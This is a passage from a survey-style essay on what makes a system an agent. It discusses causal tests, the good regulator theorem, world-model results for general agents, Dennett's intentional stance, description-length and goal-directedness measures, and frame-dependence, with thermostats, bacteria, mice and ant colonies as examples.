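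Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five strong assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after every intervention, which real mice don't do. Another is that different agents don't share a utility, so the procedure treats a person and a robot working toward the same goal as one agent. A third is that only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms. The proof therefore shows that the procedure finds whatever fits this account of a decision, and we need some other reason to think the account fits agency.

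### The thermostat's designer and the bacterium's ancestors

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls below the setting, the thermostat switches the unit on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. It never reverses its rule. It does run an ordinary heater for longer on a cold night, but that is the same policy applied to different temperatures. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same definition and excludes the thermostat for the same reason.

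Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater cooled. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so they count this larger system as an agent. Similarly, for most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's policy according to the rewards it receives, they count the training process as an agent. The finished program generally isn't one, because its policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from whatever created it.

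They don't extend this to evolution, but there seems to be no good reason to limit it to designers. If a bacterium has a fixed reflex to swim toward aspartate, and aspartate starts leading to poison instead of food, the bacterium will keep swimming toward it and die. Over many generations, though, cells that respond weakly to aspartate leave more descendants, and the reflex may fade or reverse. The lineage therefore passes the test that the individual bacterium fails, at least roughly, since evolution doesn't reliably find the best response. This would be awkward for Barandiaran and colleagues, whose clearest example of an agent is a swimming bacterium.

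Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, raises a similar worry without using causal graphs. If natural selection has "pre-decided" how a bacterium responds to each signal, the bacterium no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. He therefore locates agency in choices that selection has left open. A gazelle that sees a lion approaching has inherited reasons both to keep feeding and to run, and it has to weigh them in circumstances that none of its ancestors faced exactly. *E. coli* sometimes pauses when its receptors give conflicting signals, but Desmond leaves open whether the cell itself determines what it does next. It may not, because a rule for resolving conflicts can also be inherited. His proposal also excludes the simple case of a bacterium swimming toward food without conflicting signals.

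Potter and Mitchell's account suggests a better reply, because they distinguish what triggers a response from what explains why the system responds that way. Selection among its ancestors explains why the bacterium has its reflex, but the cell itself detects the aspartate and swims. In their view, this history also makes the signal meaningful to the cell, so the history supports its agency. If being shaped by the past disqualified bacteria as agents, it would also disqualify people. The reply is less useful for distinguishing bacteria from thermostats, since a thermostat also detects and responds, and its history of design explains why.

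Another reply is that the test's answer depends on what we choose to include in the model. Kenton and colleagues accept this for their labels. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. Their procedure labels the blueprint as the decision if the model includes it, and the finished thermometer otherwise. This is close to Rovelli's view that an agent is where we stop tracing causes in an account, although once we have chosen the variables, experiments determine how they respond.

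The length of time matters as much as the variables. Kenton and colleagues measure a mechanism after any learning has settled, so the same system can pass over a long period and fail over a short one. The bacterium's lineage may need thousands of generations to adapt, and the mouse a few dozen trials. A person may need no trials, because if someone tells her that the hot and cold taps are reversed, she can turn the right one the first time.

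## Modelling the surroundings

A *world model* is internal structure that carries information about how the surroundings behave and respond. For example, a person who knows how taps work can act immediately when told that the hot and cold taps are swapped. Having a world model may be what separates agents from things that merely react. A cat that finds the door shut may go to the window because it remembers the window, whereas a rolling ball stops at the first ridge. But people disagree about what counts as a model, with definitions ranging from one that a single electron can meet to one that only a very capable planner is sure to meet.

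### Sorting what comes in

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) defines an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. Its standard for modelling is low, since a system that sorts the data it receives into categories counts as having a model. Such a system is an agent if the sorting affects what it does next.

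This account is narrower than Rovelli's, which can count any interacting system as an agent. Barzegar and colleagues exclude a particle without parts or internal variety, because it has nothing to sort its data with. But they accept that an electron would be an agent if it categorised its interactions by its position and spin. They also say that an atom can qualify only if we treat it as a collection of particles rather than a single thing.

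A thermostat also meets the definition, since it sorts temperatures into those that call for heat and those that don't. It is hard to say why a hillside doesn't meet it too. Rain cuts channels that reflect where water ran before and direct the water from the next storm. Barzegar and colleagues could reply that a hillside doesn't process information, but then we would need to know what information processing is, which the concept of modelling was supposed to explain.

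They respond to the objection that their notion is too thin by adding levels. At the lowest level, a system only sorts. At the second, its models feed back on one another. At the third, it draws on stored patterns from its past, and it may also construct situations it has never encountered and prepare for them. People who say that agents have world models usually mean something like the third level.

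### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby tried to prove that good control requires a model. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. To hit the bird, the hunter has to adjust to changes in its path, the wind and the light.

Their proof uses three variables. $S$ is the state of the system, which takes each of its values with a fixed probability. $R$ is the regulator's response, and the regulator can see $S$ perfectly. Together, $R$ and $S$ determine the outcome, $Z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

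$$H(Z)=-\sum_{z}p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, even if that outcome is undesirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats an example of a thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350 °F, which does very well by this standard.

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other.
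2. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy would fall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never randomises in this way.
3. It may still randomise between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves the entropy unchanged.
4. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives exactly one response to each state, so $R=h(S)$ for some function $h$.

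For example, suppose three states are equally likely, and in one of them the regulator tosses a coin to choose its response. If the usual outcome occurs five times in six and another outcome once in six, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that leads to the usual outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system only because the function $h$ exists, and $h$ can be constant. If pressing a certain button leads to the same outcome in every state, the best regulator can press it every time and still count as a model of the system, even though it ignores the system's state. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) judges the result correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it succeeds as a regulator, but their proof shows only that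 its responses should depend on the state of the environment without needless randomness.

### Whether a thermostat has a model

People who discuss the theorem disagree about whether a thermostat models anything. Some say its model is built into its structure. Its engineers knew that heaters warm rooms, so they built it to turn the heater on when the room is cold. Evolution did something similar for bacteria, whose genes reflect the surroundings in which their ancestors survived.

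Others reply that only the engineers have a model. The engineers can say what would happen if the heater were twice as powerful. The thermostat compares two temperatures and operates a switch, and none of its parts predicts what the heater will do. Some control systems do contain models, so we have to examine how a particular device works to find out whether it has one.

Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because they largely set aside regulators like thermostats. An ordinary thermostat responds to room temperature, the outcome it controls, so it can correct an error only after the error has begun. Conant and Ashby consider this inferior to responding to the cause of the error. A cow does both. A centre in its brain makes it generate more heat once its blood has cooled, but its skin normally detects cold air first, and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood temperature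 falls.

Comparing the thermostat with a controller whose sensor is outdoors helps show what each contains. Suppose again that the heater, running constantly, can keep a house 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. When it is 10 °C outside, the outdoor controller runs the heater half the time to hold the house at 20 °C. The owner then insulates the house, so the heater can keep it 25 degrees warmer. At 10 °C outside, the controller still runs the heater half the time, and the house settles at 22.5 °C. An ordinary thermostat reduces the running time to 40% and keeps the house at 20 °C.

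The outdoor controller's rule depended on how fast the house loses heat, so insulating the house made the rule wrong. The thermostat's rule contains no information about heat loss, so insulation can't make it wrong. It does depend on the heater warming the room, so it fails if an electrician rewires the heater to cool. The thermostat's structure therefore seems to reflect one fact about its surroundings, but if that counts as a model, the word means very little. The comparison also shows that a regulator can sometimes do better by responding to errors than by relying on a model.

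### When memory has to hold a model

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the result in two stages. The first stage lets the regulator have imperfect evidence about the system, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it used its evidence to calculate the probability of each state of the system and chose its response from those probabilities alone, though it need not actually make this calculation. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends a version of this stage to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

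In the second stage, the evidence arrives in two parts, and the regulator has to remember something about the first part until it sees the second. Suppose a gambler looks at the sky in the morning and learns at noon which bet on rain is available. If the only possible bet is at even odds, she needs to remember only whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds vary, she needs to remember more, because a 60% chance of rain and a 70% chance call for different decisions about a bet that is worth taking only above 65%. But she doesn't need to distinguish between two skies that both mean a 70% chance.

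Wentworth proves that a regulator's memory must hold exactly these probabilities under four conditions:

- It makes optimal decisions.
- Its information arrives at different times, so it has to store some of it.
- It stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The later information can present it with enough different problems that any difference in the probabilities matters for at least one of them.

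Here the model is inside the system, since the regulator's memory has to contain it. It represents the state of the surroundings but need not include how they would respond to every action.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of its world. The methyl groups on its receptors do store information for later use. But a cell following one attractant always faces the same choice between swimming on and tumbling. By Wentworth's reasoning, even an optimal cell would need to store only what bears on that choice, which could be much less than a full set of probabilities about its surroundings.

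### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that covers ordinary thermostats. They consider a system and an environment that affect each other step by step without randomness. An observer chooses a *good set* of combined states, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C. The system is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, the combined state stays in the good set forever.

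A simple thermostat shows how the theorem works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on, and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it alone. If it starts at 19 °C with the heater on, it cycles through four combinations:

| Heater | Room temperature | What happens next |
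|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | The room warms to 20 °C and the heater stays on |
| On | 20 °C | The room warms to 21 °C and the heater turns off |
| Off | 21 °C | The room cools to 20 °C and the heater stays off |
| Off | 20 °C | The room cools to 19 °C and the heater turns on |

An observer can now interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change consistently. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 °C, ran the heater for a step and then read 21 °C would rule out every other temperature. The new belief, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C, still includes 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues let the believer forget details, so the new belief may be vaguer than the evidence warrants.

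They prove that every good regulator can be interpreted this way, and that the beliefs attributed to it always imply that its goal is being met. The theorem also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature, and the beliefs are still about its environment. But the model depends partly on the observer. If the observer widens the good set to 18–22 °C and includes every starting point from which the thermostat can stay within it, "on" comes to mean any temperature from 18 to 21 °C, although the thermostat hasn't changed.

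The theorem even applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. They suggest that the difference depends on how closely a system's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but don't yet have a measure of this. Without one, the theorem can't distinguish agents from other regulators, because every good regulator has a model in this sense.

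### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use stricter criteria for both models and agents. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. They assume a finite environment in which the true probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and every state can be reached from every other.

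The agent must be able to pursue any of a large range of goals. A simple goal requires something to happen now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put simple ones in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. They can also include alternative ways to succeed. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

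Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a world model from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a box 70% of the time, and the robot has to attempt ten lifts. We give it a goal that it can meet by predicting either "at most $r$ successes" or "more than $r$", and its first move commits it to one of these predictions.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Better choice |
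|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

An optimal robot changes its choice when $r$ rises from 6 to 7. An observer who knows nothing about the gripper can infer that it succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. If there were 100 lifts and the choice changed at 70, the range would narrow to 69.4% to 70.4%.

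For an imperfect agent, if $P$ is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P=0.7$ and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error bound is about 0.23 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models with a low average error even from agents that failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part, and shows that competence at fewer goals is enough.

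Agents whose goals concern only the next step are an exception. To choose well between two levers, such an agent only needs to know which one is more likely to work. It would make the same choice if the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about how large the probabilities are.

The main theorem therefore doesn't apply to simple organisms. Nobody can ask a bacterium, for example, to find aspartate, then serine, and then return to where it began. The exemption shows only that some agents with immediate goals can do without world models, so bacteria may still have them. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. The theorem is strong evidence against applying this view to very flexible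 agents, but not against applying it to bacteria.

### The agent structure problem

Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy, its overall pattern of choices, contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. They point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, even though it may behave as if it does.

The *agent structure problem* is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggests that a process which succeeds in a wide range of worlds would have to model which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly, and he asks how to prove this. The problem is part of a wider search for what Wentworth calls selection theorems, which are results about the internal structures that evolution, training or other kinds of selection tend to produce.

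The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the action an excellent planner would take for every goal and every possible history of observations. A machine that looks up its actions in this table behaves exactly like the planner, so an observer could recover the same world model from its choices. But the machine has no separate part that predicts anything or compares possible actions.

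One proposal is to limit the size of the system. With ten possible observations per step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of 20 steps, and the table needs an entry for each history under every goal. A system with much less storage would have to exploit regularities in its surroundings, and a model is one way to do so. Wentworth's theorem similarly requires the regulator to store as little as possible. Another proposal is to ask where the table came from. If a planner filled it in, the agent-like structure lies in the process that produced the table, much as Kenton and colleagues attribute a thermostat's adaptation to its designers.

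Limiting a system's size isn't enough, because a small system can also succeed without a model if one simple rule works everywhere. A thermostat is in effect a lookup table with two entries, and it can keep both a draughty house and a well-insulated one warm without detecting which it is in. Bacteria climb gradients of many different strengths by running and tumbling. A theorem that derives agent-like structure from success therefore has to require success at tasks so varied that no simple reactive rule can handle them all. A person could plausibly succeed at such tasks, but a thermostat or a bacterium that only follows gradients wouldn't.

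## Agency as a way of describing a system

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues lets an observer attribute beliefs even to a doorstop, which has nothing inside it that resembles a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that attributing beliefs was the right place to start. On his view, we should ask how well we can predict a system by treating it as an agent, and we don't need to look inside it for whatever makes it one. Assuming that a cat wants its dinner lets us predict where it will go at six o'clock, but assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what we can predict from the law of falling bodies.

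### The three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains his view with a chess-playing computer. A person playing against it can try to predict its next move in three ways:

- From the *physical stance*, she applies the laws of nature to the actual state of its circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long.
- From the *design stance*, she works out what its program will do, on the assumption that every part does its job.
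- From the *intentional stance*, she attributes goals and information to the computer, such as the goal of checkmate and knowledge of where the pieces are. She then works out the best move and expects the computer to make it.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to rely on the intentional stance. The intentional stance fails when the program has a weakness and plays a bad move, just as the design stance fails when a part breaks. A repairman needs the physical stance, because a fault is a departure from the design. Dennett considers the choice of stance practical, and one person can switch stances without contradiction.

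Dennett calls anything we can predict from the intentional stance an *intentional system*, and says that a thing is one only in relation to someone's attempts to explain and predict it. The definition covers both animals and computers, and doesn't require them to "really" have beliefs and desires. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain. Dennett argues that we could even use the intentional stance to predict the inhabitants of another planet, because natural selection would have given them responses that usually suit their needs.

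### What a perfect predictor would miss

If agents are whatever we predict best from the intentional stance, a being that could calculate the motion of every particle would apparently find no agents. Agency would then reflect only our limited ability to calculate. Robert Nozick raised an objection of this kind. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, a Spanish article on Dennett's realism, summarises Dennett's reply in "True Believers" that an extraterrestrial who predicted everything from the physical stance would still miss something real.

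For example, a cat might reach its bowl through the door one evening, through the window the next and down the stairs on the third. The extraterrestrial correctly predicts the path of every molecule each evening. It could also calculate, one case at a time, what the cat would have done from any other starting point. But it could do all this without noticing what the cat's paths have in common, which is that nearly all of them end at the food.

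In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to make this precise with a picture of 900 dots. A program prints rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, which produces five black bars. It then changes some of the dots at random. One can transmit the picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions.

Suppose the rule takes 50 bits to state. If it gets nine dots wrong, specifying which ones takes about 70 more bits, so the total is about 120. If it gets a quarter of the dots wrong, the total is about 775 bits, which is still shorter than listing every dot. If it gets half wrong, the total is about 945 bits, which is longer than the list, so the rule no longer helps. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

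Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in much the same way. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points but help physicists describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost is equally well defined but has no use. He calls his position mild realism and places it between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind.

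This answers the objection well, because the short description of the cat exists even if the perfect predictor doesn't need it. But the criterion is very easy to meet. A formula also compresses the positions of a falling stone, so being a real pattern doesn't distinguish agents from stones. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for its purpose, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how the intentional level relates to the physical one.

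Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, which measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way. For example, a short program could translate the voltages in a chess computer into moves. One could also read a game of chess into the jostling of molecules in a stone, but the program for doing so would have to contain the whole game.

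### Every behaviour maximises something

The intentional stance faces another difficulty, which is that goals are easy to find if we are free to invent them. When a stone rolls down a hill, hits a fence and stops, we can define a utility function that equals 1 if the stone does exactly this and 0 if it does anything else. The stone has then maximised its utility. For any sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the function

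$$U(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x=(a_1,\dots,a_T)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

makes that sequence the best possible one. A function that is zero for every outcome works too, as Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out, because all actions are then equally good. This is the *triviality problem*. If maximising some utility function is enough to be an agent, everything is an agent.

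In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version of this. They consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly at random. An observer attributes to it a *teleo-environment*, consisting of the surroundings the system supposedly believes it is in and a goal it supposedly has there. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of reaching the goal at least once.

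Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. One might hope to exclude the trivial ones by requiring that the system's behaviour be the *only* best way to reach the goal. But McGregor and colleagues show that this excludes only systems that behave randomly. Their argument has two parts, with the full proofs in a technical companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025):

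1. If a system's behaviour involves no chance, attribute to it the belief that the slightest departure from what it actually does would end all hope of success. Its actual behaviour is then the only best one.
2. If it sometimes goes left and sometimes right in the same situation, and this mixture is best, then always going left must be just as good. The mixture can't be the only best behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone. The result doesn't apply in the same way to systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver lives off the second exit of a motorway and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Choosing at random, with an even chance of turning off at each exit, gets him home a quarter of the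 time, and no other rule does as well for a driver with his memory.

Beliefs attributed in this way can also be odd. Suppose a sailor in distress has fired a flare to the north, and there is a 90% chance that a ship saw it. She should fire her second flare to the south, because she needs it only if the first went unseen, and in that case the only ship is to the south. An observer could explain this choice by saying she believes there is no ship to the north, although there probably is one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, provided the system is also assumed not to have succeeded yet. The proof covers systems without limits on their abilities, and some with limits.

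Because one system can have many interpretations, Biehl and Virgo propose in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) that "agent" should refer to a physical system paired with a decision problem it can be interpreted as solving. A thermostat paired with the problem of keeping a room warm would be one agent, and the same thermostat paired with another problem would be a different agent. This definition is consistent, but it gives no criterion for which pairs are worth considering. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own framework, which determines which attributions are permissible but not which are better.

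### Agents and devices

We can rank descriptions by how simple they are. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept that any system can be described either as an agent or as a *device*. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent description gives a goal and derives the outputs from it. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two kinds of description and use Bayes' rule to update the odds as they observe the system's behavior. In the most general version of their method, a description of $\ell$ bits has a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each additional bit halves it.

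If one agent description and one device description fit the behaviour equally well, and nothing else fits, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}=2^{\,\ell_{\text{device}}-\ell_{\text{agent}}}$$

For example, the odds favor a 12-bit agent description over a 20-bit mechanical one by $2^{8}$, or 256 to 1. If somebody then discovers an 8-bit mechanical description, the odds for the agent description fall to $2^{-4}$, or 1 to 16.

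Comparing the length of a system's goal description with that of its mechanical description deals well with invented goals. A utility function that rewards exactly what a system did has to list everything it did, so it is no shorter than a mechanical description containing the same list. The comparison also gives sensible answers in familiar cases. "The stone wants to reach the ground" is short but doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline because "if it is too cold, turn on the heater" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

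Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with mistakes. The device hypotheses were rules that determined each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle.

| What the triangle did | Favoured hypothesis | Approximate odds |
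|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The indirect route provides more evidence of agency than the direct one because the balloon was much harder to reach. The result for random movement is less informative because the method compares only two hypotheses, and neither predicted the movement well.

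In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The agent hypotheses fit these movements far better than the device hypotheses if they allowed the agent's goal to change, and much worse if they didn't. Whether an observer classes the triangle as an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

The reversal of the odds from 256:1 to 1:16 raises a similar worry, since the system didn't change when somebody found the shorter mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues accept this because they intend the odds to express an observer's subjective probability. Someone who wants agency to be a fact about the system could follow Dennett and use the shortest description that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. On this view, the system was always a device and the earlier observers were wrong. However, no general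 method can identify the shortest description of something, so we could never be certain that a cat, for example, was an agent.

The length of a description also depends on the language we use. "It wants to win at Go" is short only in a language that already has a word for Go. Switching languages can change the lengths only by a limited amount, but a few bits would be enough to change whether a thermostat counts as an agent, though probably not whether a cat does.

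### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't compare goals with mechanical descriptions. They measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or its right. The mouse can tell which, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

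1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. For each success rate, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how successful it is.
3. See which of these behaviours best predicts the actual mouse, and compare its predictions with those of a coin toss.

Here the best prediction is that the mouse will go toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its score, using natural logarithms, is

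$$(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)-\ln 0.5=-0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. The same calculation for other mice and another goal gives:

| What the mouse does | Score if the goal concerns the cheese | Score if the goal concerns which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
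| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success.

The mouse that always goes left has no apparent interest in the cheese, but by their measure it is perfectly goal-directed toward going left. If goals can refer to both the direction the mouse goes and the position of the cheese, every mouse that follows a fixed rule scores 0.69. The measure is useful only if we exclude goals about the system's own actions and consider what those actions bring about. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose. A low score may mean only that we chose the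 wrong one, so they treat the score as a measure of evidence of goal-directedness.

They also tested the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal beyond it. As the goal grew from one square to four, even the best behaviour scored lower, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the score stayed high when the method could search for other goals, because the best route led to the nearest goal squares and so looked like an attempt to reach those in particular.

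The measure doesn't distinguish thermostats from animals. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores as high as the perfect mouse. This result fits the aim of MacDermott and colleagues, who set out to measure goal-directedness, which they regard as only one aspect of agency.

### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that choices like these are unavoidable. They call agency *frame-dependent*, meaning that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to prior commitments. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions but split normativity into having a goal and adapting behaviour to pursue it, then argue that each of the resulting four properties depends on a choice.

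To treat a system as an individual, we have to choose its boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of what she observes or part of what she observes with. We face the same choice with a learning program, whose boundary can include its random number generator and the layers that process its inputs, or only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change which behaviour counts as best for the program.

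We have to choose which causes to include when we decide whether a system is the source of its action. Rovelli accepts this, as do Kenton and colleagues.

Describing a system as an agent requires choosing which goals count as meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

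Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we choose to count. A thermostat is adaptive if switching on and off is enough, but not if its policy must change, as Kenton and colleagues require.

These arguments don't fully support the conclusion. Abel and colleagues claim only that in some cases two reasonable choices of variables give different answers about the source of an action, and that many systems are adaptive by one standard and not by another. It doesn't follow that, for every system, the answer to whether it is an agent varies. People may reasonably draw the boundary of a cat in different places without any of them concluding that the cat isn't an agent. Abel and colleagues also say that they haven't yet defined a frame precisely or proved their claim formally.

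Even if they are right, dependence on a frame wouldn't make agency unreal. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both statements are true. Likewise, the score of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time depends on the choice of goal, but anyone who calculates it with respect to the cheese will get 0.19.

However, there is a rule for converting velocities from one frame to another, and nobody has an equivalent for judgements about agency. An observer moving along the track at speed $u$ can convert any ordinary speed $v$ into her own frame by calculating $v-u$. Some quantities are the same in every such frame. If another train is travelling in the same direction at 60 km/h, the difference between the trains' speeds is 40 km/h for every observer. Nobody knows what would stay the same when judgements about agency are converted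 between frames.

But some frames for agency predict behavior better than others, whereas all steadily moving frames work equally well for physics. Assuming that the rock is trying to convince people that it is a rock doesn't help predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest predictive power might be a way to choose one. If it is, agency may be less relative than velocity, since a cat probably counts as an agent in most frames that predict it well, and a rock in very few.

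### The ant colony

In many species of ant, a worker that finds food leaves a chemical trail on her way back to the nest. Other workers tend to follow the stronger trails, and strengthen them if they find food. Unused trails evaporate. If someone moves the food or blocks the path, the colony soon forms a new route, although no ant has a map or directs the others.

An economist can model an ant colony as a market in which the strength of a trail works like a price and attracts labour to where it is most productive. A biologist can model the colony as a superorganism, with the workers as its cells. A cognitive scientist can model it as an information processor that stores memories in its trails and directs its attention by moving workers. The agent is different in each model. The economist's agents are individual ants, the biologist's is the colony, and the cognitive scientist's includes the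 chemical trails.

The obvious objection is that the ants behave the same way whoever is watching. No ant pays another, so their "prices" exist only in the economist's model. Choosing between the three models may be like grouping an evenly spaced grid of dots into rows, columns or squares, when the grid itself contains no such groups.

But unlike a grouping of dots, a model of the colony can be used to make predictions. In many species the oldest workers do the foraging, which is especially dangerous. This makes sense if the colony is the agent, because it loses least when an old worker dies, but it is hard to explain as each ant's pursuit of her own gain. The biologist's model is better for this question because of how the ants behave. Their behavior doesn't depend on how observers describe it, just as a hive's ability to survive being moved depends on the bees. This counts against the idea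 that any description is as good as any other.

*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a slime mould finding its way through a maze. A control engineer can model each tube of the mould as returning to a set density while exchanging material with its neighbours. This model needs no memory and predicts that the mould won't learn from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist treats regions of the mould as parts with their own goals, and expects it to respond flexibly to unfamiliar damage. A cognitive scientist would probably say that it isn't an agent. Hallgren concludes that each field has chosen a way of compressing behaviour that suits its own predictions, and that none has discovered an inherent property. The fields do seem to choose their descriptions this way, but an experiment could show whether a slime mould learns,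 and the result wouldn't depend on the experimenter's field.

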